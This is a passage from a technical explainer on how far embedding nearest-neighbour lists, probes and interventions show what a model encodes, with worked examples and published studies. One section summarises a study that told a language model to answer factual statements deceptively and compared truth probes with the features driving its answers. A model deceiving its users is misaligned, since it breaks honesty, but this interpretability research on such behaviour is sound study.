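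With single numbers p and q, the constant is p² − q². Starting from p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, training towards pq = 4 ends at about 2.001 and 1.999. Starting from 3 and 0.1, it ends at about 3.24 and 1.23. Small initial weights therefore lead to nearly the same balance as the second objective, while with larger ones the balance still depends on the starting values.

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, studied Muon, an optimiser that makes its steps equally large in all directions. Muon follows a different conservation law, which holds only once the factors have aligned, but it also reaches nearly balanced solutions from small initial weights. They support this with calculations and experiments, but not a full proof. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) explains, however, that PᵀP − QᵀQ is exactly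 constant only under ordinary gradient flow. Each finite step of gradient descent can add a small imbalance, and other optimisers need not preserve the quantity at all.

The strongest result in favour of trained coordinates comes from *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025), which studies deep networks without activation functions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a few examples, behaves approximately as if the objective included an extra penalty on large gradients. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, this penalty favours those whose hidden states are the same up to rotation and overall scale. Two such networks give any pair of examples the same cosine similarity, even if the networks differ in width and depth and received differently transformed inputs. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning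 Theory* (2025) reports an experiment in which two such networks, trained on transformed handwritten digits, became aligned at every pair of layers.

The proof doesn't cover networks with activation functions, and its conditions are easily violated. Ziyin and Chuang show that weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in Steck and colleagues' second objective, breaks the agreement between networks with differently transformed inputs. This is compatible with the earlier finding that such a penalty makes cosines unique. For a given dataset, weight decay selects a single solution, which differs from the one the gradient penalty selects and depends on how the inputs are expressed.

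Cosines from a trained model are less arbitrary than the algebra alone suggests, but they still depend on the optimiser, the initial weights and the penalty. Changing these can alter the neighbours without making the predictions better or worse. Steck and colleagues expect the problem to persist in deep models, where different layers often have different penalties.

### A published defence of cosine

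Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts Steck and colleagues' derivation but attributes the ambiguity to training on dot products and then comparing by cosine. Bouhsine argues that the ambiguity disappears when the embeddings are scaled to length 1 "during or after training with an appropriate objective".

Normalising embeddings after training does not help a model trained on dot products. Cosine similarity already divides by the lengths, so scaling the film vectors in the opening example to length 1 leaves the cosines at 0.60 and 0.80 in version 1, and at 0.95 and 0.91 in version 2. Bouhsine concedes this by warning against using cosine on such embeddings without retraining.

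Normalising during training is a much better remedy. If the training score is itself a cosine, as in CLIP, most rescalings change the score, so they no longer give an equivalent model. The paper claims that the ambiguity vanishes, but very small collections can be exceptions. One such collection has items (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and users (0.447, 0.894) and (0.447, −0.894). Multiplying the items' first entries by 0.745 and their second entries by 1.118, and dividing the users' entries by the same numbers, makes the items and users swap vectors. All four vectors still have length 1 and every user–item cosine is the same, but the cosine between the two items drops from −0.28 to −0.60.

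This works only because both items have the same entries apart from the sign. A third item at (1, 0) would rule it out, because that item's length would fall to 0.745. With thousands of varied items, only rotations and reflections keep every length at 1, so the defence holds for realistic models trained this way. PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI papers, lists the paper as withdrawn by its author, but readers can still check the algebra above.

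Parupudi found that other measures barely improve on cosine in text encoders with well-spread vectors. This suggests that training gave those encoders coordinates that suit cosine well, but it doesn't show that only those coordinates would give the same outputs.

### Normalisation, residual connections and input tables

A network's design can also limit which changes of coordinates leave its outputs the same. Many language models divide each hidden state by a measure of its size before a layer uses it. If D stretches some directions more than others, this size changes by a factor that depends on the input, and no fixed matrix in the next layer can undo that. The next layer can still undo a rotation, because rotations don't change the size, but they don't change cosines either.

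It matters whether one takes the vector before or after normalisation, because normalisation usually ends by multiplying each entry by a trained number, its gain. Tripling one gain and dividing the next layer's weights for that entry by three leaves all outputs the same. A vector taken after the gains can therefore be rescaled as freely as the film vectors, even if the vector just before normalisation cannot.

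Residual connections add each layer's output to a running sum, so the layers share the same coordinates. Changing the coordinates of the sum requires changing everything the layers add to it and undoing the change wherever a later layer uses it. Cain acknowledges that residual connections and normalisation may restrict the choice of coordinates in large models, but tested neither.

Nielsen's shift applies to unembeddings, so it isn't a reason to avoid comparing hidden states or rows of an input table. But input tables can have a similar shift. ScoutGPT, the football model from the first section, adds a position vector to each token's row. If the same vector is added to every row and subtracted from every position vector, the sums stay the same. The predictions then stay the same too, provided the output layer doesn't use the same table, but the cosines between players change. Centring the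 players' rows removes this ambiguity, as it does for unembeddings.

### Repeating the check in equivalent coordinates

The first step is to write down what produces the vectors and what uses them, because these determine which changes leave the outputs the same.

| Vectors | Changes that leave all outputs the same | Can cosine neighbours change? |
|---|---|---|
| Factors whose training depends only on their product | Any invertible matrix, undone in the other factor | Yes |
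| Factors with separate penalties, as in the second objective | Rotations | No |
| Hidden states after ReLU | Reordering, and positive rescaling of each entry | Yes, through rescaling |
| Running sum before normalisation | Mainly rotations | No |
| Hidden states after trained gains | Rescaling of each entry | Yes |
| Unembeddings of a softmax classifier | A shift of all labels, and an invertible matrix undone in the hidden states | Yes |
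| Input rows with added position vectors | A shift of all rows, undone in the position vectors | Yes |
| Varied unit-length vectors trained on cosine | Rotations and reflections | No |

If the last column is "no", the architecture or the objective already settles the question. Otherwise, the next step is to create perhaps ten equivalent versions of the model. For a ReLU layer, one can multiply each entry by a random factor between 1 and 5 and divide the matching weights in the next layer by the same factor. For unembeddings, one can draw a random vector for each version, about as long as a typical unembedding, and add it to every unembedding. Running a few hundred inputs through each version before searching again will show whether the outputs agree up to rounding error. In Cain's tests, the scores differed by about 0.00001.

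Researchers have to fix the size of the coordinate changes in advance, because extreme changes can disrupt almost any neighbour list. A low overlap at a condition number of 1,000 means little if training never produces such coordinates. Researchers can repeat the check at condition numbers of 2, 5 and 20 to see how quickly the overlap falls, and they should report the largest condition number with the results.

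Both the overlap between the neighbour lists and their score against the labels are worth recording. Suppose a player's ten neighbours have a purity of 0.60 for position in the original coordinates and between 0.56 and 0.61 in the equivalent versions, but only six of the ten names stay the same. The claim that the vectors encode position would hold across these versions, but the individual names would be too unstable for a scout to rely on. If purity fell to chance in several versions, the claim would apply only to the coordinates this training run happened to produce.

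Another option is to use a comparison that gives the same result in all equivalent coordinates. Steck and colleagues suggest computing cosines between rows of XABᵀ, the model's predictions, instead of between embeddings. For a softmax classifier, one can similarly compare the vectors of centred scores for all labels, which depend only on the probabilities. The resulting neighbour lists show which inputs lead to similar predictions, which is a narrower question than what the hidden states encode. Whitening, which Cain recommends, keeps the comparison inside the layer. It makes any two versions of the embeddings related by an invertible matrix agree up to rotation, but it can erase the category differences that the check was meant to find.

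## What neighbours do not show about how a model reasons

If a model solves a puzzle correctly and the nearest neighbours of its hidden state all come from puzzles with the same answer, that is evidence that the hidden state encodes the answer. It doesn't show whether later layers use the answer from that state, or what steps the model took to find it.

A model can encode information and fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials in which a model picked a wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe trained on the final hidden states of such trials found the correct answer 73.9% of the time, against about 2% for guessing, even though the model's own unembeddings gave a wrong answer a higher score on the same vectors.

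### The comparisons a model makes

A typical language model multiplies its vectors with each other in two places. At the output, it multiplies the final hidden state with the unembeddings. Inside the network, attention decides how much information each position takes from the others, using the score

(W_Q h_i)·(W_K h_j) / √d.

Here h_i is the hidden state at the position that collects information, h_j is the hidden state at a position it could collect from, and W_Q and W_K are trained matrices. Researchers call W_Q h_i the query and W_K h_j the key, and each has d entries. This query is different from the query in a neighbour search.

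Both positions belong to the same input. The hidden states of two separate inputs do not interact in the model, so only the analyst computes the cosine between them.

Even within one input, attention scores differ from cosine similarities. Suppose a pronoun has the hidden state (1, 0) and a name has (0, 1). W_Q turns the pronoun's state into the query (0, 1), and W_K leaves both states unchanged. The pronoun's attention score with the name is then 1 before the division by √d, although their cosine similarity is 0. Its score with another pronoun that has the same hidden state is 0, although their cosine similarity is 1.

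Cosine similarity can be just as misleading about the output. In the next example, the unembeddings are (0, 3) for "yes" and (0, −3) for "no".

| Final hidden state | Cosine with u | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = (10, 1) | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.998 |
| v = (10, −1) | 0.98 | −3 | 3 | 0.002 |
| w = (−10, 1) | −0.98 | 3 | −3 | 0.998 |

The vector v is a close neighbour of u but produces the opposite answer, while w points almost the opposite way from u and produces the same answer as u. The first entry makes up 99% of each vector's squared length, but neither unembedding uses it.

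Very close neighbours do have to produce similar scores. The scores for an answer y under u and v differ by (u − v)·g(y), which can't exceed |u − v| × |g(y)|. In the example, |u − v| is 2 and the unembeddings have length 3, so the scores can differ by at most 6, and they do differ by 6. If the cosine were 0.9999 and the lengths stayed the same, |u − v| would be about 0.14 and the scores could differ by at most 0.43. The cosine needed to keep the scores within a given range depends on the lengths of the vectors, which cosine doesn't measure.

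### Strategic neighbours from co-occurrence counts

A system that does no reasoning can also produce good neighbours. In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) trained GloVe on 2.9 gigabytes of chess games between human experts. GloVe learns one fixed vector per token from counts of how often tokens occur near each other. Each distinct move was a single token, so GloVe had no access to the parts of "Qf7+", the notation for a queen move to f7 that gives check. Kim and Sandholm also took vectors for the same moves from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which processes the notation as text. The table lists the five nearest neighbours of each move.

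| Move | GloVe, trained on games | OpenAI model, reading the notation |
|---|---|---|
| exd8=Q (a pawn captures on d8 and becomes a queen) | exd8=Q+, Rcxd8, exf8=Q+, Rbxd8, exf8=N+ | exd8=Q+, exd8=Q#, exf8=Q, exd8=R+, exf8=Q# |
| Qf7+ (queen to f7, check) | Qg8+, Qg6+, Qe6+, Qg7+, Qf8+ | Qf7, Qf7#, Qxf7+, Qxf7, Qf5+ |
| Bxb5 (a bishop captures on b5) | Nxb5, cxb5, axb5, Nb5, Qxb5 | Bxb5+, Bxb5#, Bxb6, Bxb6+, Bxb3 |

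GloVe has no board, no rules and no way to choose a move, yet its neighbours look as if they were chosen by someone who understands chess, because the strategy in its vectors came from the people who played the games. For example, the neighbours of the bishop's capture on b5 include captures on the same square by a knight, two pawns and a queen, probably because these moves tend to follow the same preparations and precede the same recaptures.

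The OpenAI neighbours look sensible too, but many reflect similar spelling. "Bxb6" differs from "Bxb5" by one character, yet the same bishop could never make both captures, because b5 and b6 are different colours and a bishop stays on one colour. Someone who saw only the first row of the table could hardly tell the two kinds of vector apart, so a reader needs to check how the vectors were made.

The origin of the strategy is even clearer in Kim and Sandholm's poker experiment, because they computed it before training the embeddings. In their version of a simple poker game, each player gets one of 256 cards. GloVe learned from a billion hands generated with an equilibrium strategy, from which neither player can gain by deviating. The nearest neighbours of dealing a player card 127 were deals of cards 119 to 126. The co-occurrence counts already contained the order of the cards, because an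 equilibrium player bets differently with strong and weak cards and every record ended with the amounts won and lost.

The chess lists cover three moves that the researchers chose, and the paper gives no success rate for them. They still show that a model doesn't need to plan to place strategically related moves near each other. For a larger model of chess or football, GloVe trained on the same sequences would be a good crude baseline.

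Evidence that a model encodes information about the future needs similar caution. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies whether hidden states encode later events in a story, notes that this information may simply help the model predict the current word. It cites work that sets a higher standard for planning, which requires an intervention to change both the future target and the text that prepares for it.

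### Properties that the neighbours miss

The opposite error is to conclude that a property is absent because the neighbours are uninformative. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) used each of four BERT-family models to make three vectors for the same sentence: the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of one random token. They compared these vectors by cosine, then trained linear classifiers on each kind of vector for 216 tasks, most of them linguistic.

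In Electra, the average and the special token's vector were almost at right angles but performed about equally well. On one test of agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this book" and "these books", the average scored 0.973 and the special token's vector 0.918. The random token's vector was very close to the average but scored only 0.809. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together, but on the same test the average scored 0.664 and the special token's vector 0.336.

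Vectors nearly at right angles can share information. Suppose the average is (10, 0, s) and the special token's vector is (0, 10, s), where s is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Their cosine is about 0.01, but a probe that reads the third entry works on both. Nastase and Merlo trained a small network to recognise 14 patterns of phrases and found something similar in Electra, where a network trained on one kind of vector also worked on the others. In DeBERTa, whose average and special-token vectors were also nearly at right angles, the network failed to recognise the patterns at all.

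The study compares different vectors of the same sentence, not the neighbours of different sentences. In a normal search, all the vectors are of the same kind, so they would share the large first and second entries in the example, and centring would remove them. The results are good evidence that cosine is a poor measure of how much linearly readable information two vectors share, but they don't show how often a neighbour list would miss a property.

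The speech models that Sternberg and colleagues studied are more informative on this point. Besides searching for text neighbours, they trained linear probes to identify the word being spoken and the next word. The table shows how often the right word was among the top ten in one of their models, with figures for other words of similar frequency in brackets.

| Recordings and target | Neighbour search | Linear probe |
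|---|---|---|
| Natural speech, current word | 40.3% (6.3%) | 89.4% (8.2%) |
| Natural speech, next word | 20.0% (6.4%) | 57.4% (6.7%) |
| Synthetic prompts, current word | 68.1% (14.8%) | 87.7% (9.3%) |
| Synthetic prompts, next word | 41.2% (11.3%) | 30.6% (6.8%) |

On natural speech, the probe found more than twice as many current words as the neighbour search. The gap was widest for VoxPopuli, one of the seven collections of recordings, where the neighbour search found 26.3% of the words and the probe found 91.5%. Someone with only the neighbour lists might have concluded that the model loses three-quarters of the words in those recordings.

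The two methods were tested under different conditions. The probe learned from five million labelled positions in the People's Speech collection and chose among at least 10,000 tokens, while the neighbour search used no labels and had a different set of candidates. The probe also seems to have learned features particular to its training material. Its score for the next word was 70.9% on People's Speech but between 39.4% and 57.6% on the other six collections. This may be why it scored lower than the neighbour search on the synthetic prompts, which end differently from ordinary conversation.

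### Do the speech models work in text?

Sternberg and colleagues' title claims that these models "latently work in text". The evidence that they encode spoken words in a text-like form is strong, because three methods agree and all beat the frequency controls. How often the right word appeared also depended on training. With the unembeddings, it appeared for 61.9% of spoken words in the official model, which started as a text model and was then trained on sequences that mix speech and text. The figure was 3.8% for a model that started as a text model but was not trained on mixed sequences, and 2.2% for one trained on mixed sequences from random weights.

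The signal is less continuous than the title suggests. In these scores, a match counts at any layer as well as at any position. The unembeddings recovered 33.9% of words at the word's last position alone, and the average over positions was 22.9%. Of the words recovered at least once, 37.7% stayed recoverable for five or more layers in a row.

"Work in text" also implies that the models use the text-like form, which the study didn't test. Models with more recoverable words did better on factual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but starting from a text model could improve both. Another possible reason for the encoding is that mixed sequences switch from speech to text mid-sentence, so the model has to be able to continue in writing at almost any point. It could keep the written word available for this even if its speech predictions never depended on it. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge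 that decoding doesn't establish use, and they leave interventions for future work.

### Neighbours and the associations a model produces

If a model's neighbours reflect how it uses words, they should resemble the associations it produces when asked. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *From Associations to Activations*, using eight language models and 5,000 English nouns. In a forced-choice task, each model was given a noun and 16 candidates, and picked the two most related to it. This was repeated until every noun had been a candidate once for every other noun. In a free-association task, the model gave five associated words for each noun, 126 times over. Two nouns counted as similar if the model gave similar responses to them.

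The researchers centred the hidden states, compared them by cosine, and measured how closely the similarities agreed. They used the same procedure for FastText, an older set of static word vectors, and for the average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models.

| Compared with the model's hidden states | Correlation of similarities | Neighbour overlap, k = 5 | Neighbour overlap, k = 200 |
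|---|---|---|---|
| Its forced choices | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Its free associations | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

At k = 5, the overlap expected by chance is 0.001, so the link to behaviour is real, but on average four of the five neighbours differ. At k = 200, the overlap expected by chance rises to 0.04. Other models' hidden states predict a model's neighbours much better than that model's own choices do, so most of what the neighbour lists contain seems to be common to language models rather than specific to how this one responds. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities for unseen words, adding the model's own behaviour to the other predictors raised the explained variation only from 56.9% to 58.7%.

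Some of the mismatch may come from noise. The forced-choice task compares each pair of words in only one trial per cue, and free associations are spread over so many words that two nouns rarely share responses. The correlations are also averages over all layers and four ways of extracting the vectors, some of which worked better than others. Schiekiera and colleagues call their results correlational and suggest removing parts of the hidden states to check whether the associations change as predicted.

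### Refuting a claim that information is gone

Neighbours are much better evidence against a claim that someone has removed a property from a set of vectors. The classic case is gender bias in word vectors. A method from 2016 took a gender direction, roughly the difference between "he" and "she", and set every gender-neutral word's component along it to zero. A later method trained GloVe so that most gender information ended up in one entry of each vector, which users could delete. Both methods worked well by the measure they targeted.

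Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether word vectors still grouped words by gender after two debiasing methods. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original associations 92.5% of the time after the first method, down from 99.9%, and 85.6% after the second, down from 100%. Chance is about 50%.

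The treatment had hardly changed which words lay close together. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore measured a word's bias by the share of its k nearest neighbours that were originally male-associated. The correlation between this share and the word's original bias was 0.741 before the first treatment and 0.686 after it.

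A single direction that makes up little of each vector contributes little to the cosine, like preferred foot in the earlier football example. Deleting that direction leaves the rest of the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" as similar as before, and if those remaining similarities follow gender stereotypes, the neighbours will too.

The original groups also differ in topic. The words most strongly associated with women included "petite" and "breastfeeding", and those most strongly associated with men included "rookie" and "training_camp". The clusters might therefore reflect subjects such as sport and family rather than a separate trace of gender. Even then, the claim of removal would be wrong, because a system that learns from these vectors could still recover the gender association. After the first treatment, a classifier trained on 1,000 words recovered it for 88.9% of 4,000 others.

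Grouped neighbours show that the embeddings still contain the information, but a lack of grouping doesn't show that it is gone, because a probe may still find what cosine similarity misses.

### From a neighbour list to an intervention

If neighbour lists suggest that a football model's player vectors encode position, the next step is to train a probe for position and test it on players left out of its training. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models judge cause and effect, sets a useful standard for claiming that a model encodes something. The probe must recover the right answer and switch to the opposite answer when a minimal change to the input reverses which answer is right, while two control readouts, one of them along a random direction, stay at chance.

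The experimenter can then remove what the probe found. If w is the probe's direction, the vector without it is

h̃ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

For h = (3, 4) and w = (0, 2), this gives (3, 0). The experimenter should then train a new probe and repeat the neighbour search to confirm that position is no longer recoverable. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the changed vectors and measures how much worse it predicts the next event.

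The experimenter can instead swap a centre-back's component along w for a striker's and check whether the predictions become those of a striker. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, removal tests whether the property matters to the behaviour, while a swap tests whether the information the probe found is enough to produce it.

Any large enough change to the vectors will damage the predictions, so the experimenter also has to test the effect of removing random directions. The usual control removes the same number of directions, but this can be too lenient because directions that separate positions probably carry more of the vectors' variance than random ones, so removing them changes the vectors more. A stricter control also matches the size of the change.

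### Removing parts of speech from BERT

Elazar and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed linguistic properties from BERT's vectors one at a time and measured how well the model still predicted words. Their main conclusion was that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the property. Removing detailed parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5%.

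Their removal method trains a classifier to predict a property, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats this until new classifiers fail. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests and compared this method with newer ones. One of these, LEACE, provably removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict the property, while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the number of deleted directions in brackets. The unmodified model scored 94.1%.

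| Property | Old method | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (779) | 4.7% | 86.8% (41) | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (765) | 4.9% | 71.0% (45) | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (240) | 90.2% | 90.2% (12) | 94.0% |

BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so deleting 765 random directions leaves almost nothing to predict from. In two of the three cases, the old method lowered accuracy less than its random control did, so the drop was no evidence that BERT uses the property. With LEACE, the random control barely lowers accuracy, while removing detailed part-of-speech information lowers it by 23 percentage points. This is good evidence that BERT's word prediction depends on something in the 45 directions removed, though the effect is far smaller than the original experiment suggested.

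Two details limit the result. BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains the high starting accuracy, although the researchers report the same conclusions when the word was hidden. They also tested whether accuracy would recover when they supplied the correct parts of speech alongside the stripped vectors. It reached 96.8% with LEACE, but it also reached 92.2% with the old method, which had destroyed much more, so the test doesn't distinguish well between the two methods.

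### Checking that the answers are still answers

A sharp drop in accuracy can mean that the model has lost the ability to answer at all. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) used LEACE to test whether two speech models that take audio and reply in text rely on an internal transcript. In one of them, Ultravox, removing 159 text-related directions at nine layers lowered accuracy on sorting news into four topics from 82.9% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 78.9%.

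Billa concludes that the models need the text representations, and the random control supports this. But guessing among four topics would still give about 25% accuracy, and accuracy was also close to zero on tasks with only two possible answers. The removal stayed active while the model wrote its reply, so Ultravox may have recognised the topic but been unable to write it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needs text to understand speech or only to produce an answer.

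Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, guarded against this by counting valid answers. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and studied a probe that reads truth from the model's hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to split both the hidden states and the probe's direction into features. They then ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them.

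The two lists had only 2 of their top 16 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Every output was still "True" or "False", so the answers didn't change because the model had broken down. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading far more than removing the shared ones did.

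The comparison slightly favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The random control is also weak, since most features in such a dictionary are inactive for any given input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. On held-out statements, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, with a smaller gap between the shared and probe-only features. Still, the 6% rate is evidence that a probe's direction may reveal little about what drives the output.

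### What a successful intervention leaves open

Even a clear effect on the output may not be the one that the property's name suggests. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing 16 shared features from 800 statements changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", without improving the model's accuracy. The features influence the answer, but they act more like a push towards "True" than like a record of what is true that the model uses before it lies.

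The removed directions may also encode more than one property. When Billa removed the two directions that predict pitch and loudness, written text became harder to decode from the other speech model, Qwen2-Audio. A loss of accuracy after that removal could therefore come from losing information about pitch and loudness or about the text. Which directions count as separate also depends partly on the model's coordinates, which can differ between equivalent models.

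Finding no effect after erasing a property is weak evidence that the model ignores it. LEACE removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the model may still use the property in another form or use a copy elsewhere in the network. The size of the effect also depends on how the output is measured. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model that repeatedly updates two internal states as it solves mazes and other puzzles. Disabling one of the states hardly changed how many individual squares the model got right, but the share of mazes with a valid path fell by 32.5%.

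In the same study, probes could read information about the whole path from both internal states. When the researchers transplanted states from one maze to another, one of the two carried over the partly finished path more strongly. This narrows down where the model keeps its working solution, but it doesn't show how the model extends the path from one square to the next. To learn that, the researchers would have to intervene on the updates themselves and predict how each change affects the following step.

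## Whether the result carries over to new data and other models

Suppose 60% of a footballer's nearest neighbours in some model share his position, well above chance. The same result may not hold for players who joined the league after the model was trained, for players in another country, or for a second copy of the model trained from different random starting values. It can fail in any one of these cases and hold in the others, so each needs its own test.

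| Where the result should hold | Test |
|---|---|
| Unseen items from the same kind of data | Search only among players whose matches the model never saw in training |
| A different kind of data | Repeat the search in another league, with that league's labels and chance rate |
| A retrained or different model | Train again with new random seeds and a new sample of matches, then compare the scores and the lists |

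A search among unseen players works only if the model computes each player's vector from an input. If the model instead stores a learned vector for each player in a table, a new player has no vector, and training one for him means he is no longer unseen.

### Why neighbours among training items prove little

Training a classifier tends to push items with the same label together, so when a training item's nearest neighbours share its label, that may show only that the classifier fit its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones. Standard image networks still learned to give nearly every training photograph its random label. On new photographs their accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among the ten classes.

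That experiment measured accuracy, not neighbours. Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, links the two. They kept training image classifiers after the training errors had practically disappeared. The final hidden states of each class converged towards the class mean, and the centred class means approached equal lengths and equal angles to each other. The K centred class means add up to zero, so if they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, then K + K(K − 1)c = 0 and c = −1/(K − 1). With ten classes and full collapse, two training photographs have a centred cosine of 1 if they share a class and about −0.11 if they don't, so each photograph's neighbour list ranks all the others in its class first.

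The labels in that study were real, but collapse doesn't require real labels. The classification loss depends only on the final hidden states, the output layer and the labels. If a network is flexible enough to place each training photograph's hidden state anywhere, random labels lead to the same arrangement as correct ones. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, trained large networks on random labels and found that their hidden states collapsed too. A neighbour check on such a network would give a purity close to 1 for the training photographs, but about 0.10 for new photographs with random labels, because nothing in a picture predicts its label.

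A model can therefore have perfect neighbours among its training items without generalising at all. Neural collapse isn't necessarily harmful when the labels are correct, and Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy improve as they continued training. But Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the collapse often occurs on the training set and not on test data. They also found cases in which longer training made the final-layer vectors less useful for a new task.

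### Holding out identities and sources

Both the queries and the pool should come from sources not used in training. Training items in the pool can distort the search because training has already moved their embeddings towards or away from one another. Whole matches, recording sessions or documents should be held out, as with exclusions from the pool.

If the claim is about new individuals, every individual in the pool has to be new too. Testing for position then requires new players in familiar positions. Testing for identity requires at least two sessions per new player, one for the query and another for its match in the pool. Choosing the layer, k and any correction requires a separate set of held-out players.

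Running the same search on training items is still useful for comparison. If purity for position is 0.85 among training players and 0.60 among new ones, and chance is 0.25 in both pools, the advantage over chance falls from 0.60 to 0.35, which is 58% of its value on the training players.

### Recognising players the model never saw

Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split in *PlayerEmbed* to test whether a model can recognise people by how they play. Their data come from DDraceNetwork, an online game in which players swing through maps on a grappling hook. The model turns 20 seconds of key presses, mouse movements and character velocity into a vector of 128 numbers. Training raises the cosine similarity between vectors from the same player and lowers it between vectors from different players.

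The researchers trained the model on 1,000 players and held out another 1,000. They divided each player's sequences into two halves without splitting any play session. They averaged the vectors from one half into a centroid to represent that player in the pool, and drew queries from the other half. A query succeeds if its own player's centroid has the highest cosine similarity to it. Balanced accuracy averages the players' success rates, so people who played a lot don't dominate the score.

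| Players | Identities in the pool | One 20-second sequence | Six sequences averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1,000 | 0.790 | 0.950 |
| Absent from training | 2,000 | 0.621 | 0.879 |

Guessing would score 0.001 for the known players and 0.0005 for the unknown ones, so the model recognises people it never trained on. Classifiers built on simple statistics of the inputs, such as how often a player switches between keys, do much worse than the model. The best one using 151 of these statistics scored 0.395 for the 1,000 known players with six sequences.

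The gap between the groups is 0.07 with six sequences and 0.17 with one, but novelty may not explain all of it. The known players' centroids stay in the pool when the unknown players are tested, which doubles the number of possible mistakes. The groups also differ in experience, because the known players are the 1,000 with the most recorded play. A cleaner comparison would give each group a pool of 1,000 and match the groups for playing time.

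The model recognised unknown players much better when it was trained on more players. With 100 training players, it scored 0.899 on known players and 0.222 on unknown ones from a single sequence. Training on 1,000 players raised the unknown score to 0.621, even though the pool grew from 1,100 to 2,000 identities. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as a shift from fingerprinting particular players to learning patterns that transfer. The score on known players fell, but this is weaker evidence of a shift because the pool of known players was ten times larger. With six sequences, the model trained on 100 players scored 0.9998 on known players, so anyone who tested only known players would have chosen the model that generalises worst.

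These results come from one game, and the vectors may encode more than players' habits. When Schneider and colleagues mapped the players' centroids, most formed one large group, but four small groups of 20 to 30 players each matched a particular modification of the game software. Two of these modifications looked like cheating tools. A player who changes software might become hard to recognise. A test could check this by taking the query and reference sequences from different software set-ups.

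### Nearest-neighbour accuracy for image models

The researchers also compared queries with individual reference sequences and identified each player by a vote among the five nearest neighbours. With six sequences averaged, this method scored 0.913 for known players and 0.832 for unknown ones. The same kind of vote is a standard test for self-supervised vision models, which learn from pictures without labels.

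The test is usually run on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. For each validation photograph, the test finds the k training photographs with the highest cosine similarity and predicts the class by a vote among them, often giving closer neighbours more weight. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) reported that a small version of their model DINO classified 78.3% of the validation photographs correctly this way, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

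The score measures how well the class labels follow the geometry of the vectors in this collection. It differs from purity, which is the share of neighbours with the correct label. If six of a photograph's 20 neighbours show the right breed of dog and the other 14 show 14 different breeds, an unweighted vote is correct although purity is 0.30.

DINO's training included the pool photographs but not their labels, and the validation photographs come from the same collection and the same classes. A high score is therefore good evidence about new photographs of this kind. It doesn't show whether the result holds for drawings, X-rays or unfamiliar categories, or whether a system built on the vectors uses the class information.

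The test can be extended to drawings in two ways. If both the queries and the pool are drawings, it shows whether the model groups drawings by what they depict. If the queries are drawings and the pool consists of photographs, it shows whether the model places drawings near photographs of the same things. A model can pass the drawings-only test and fail the mixed one, for example by placing all drawings in a region of their own.

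### How much the lists change with the seed and the sample

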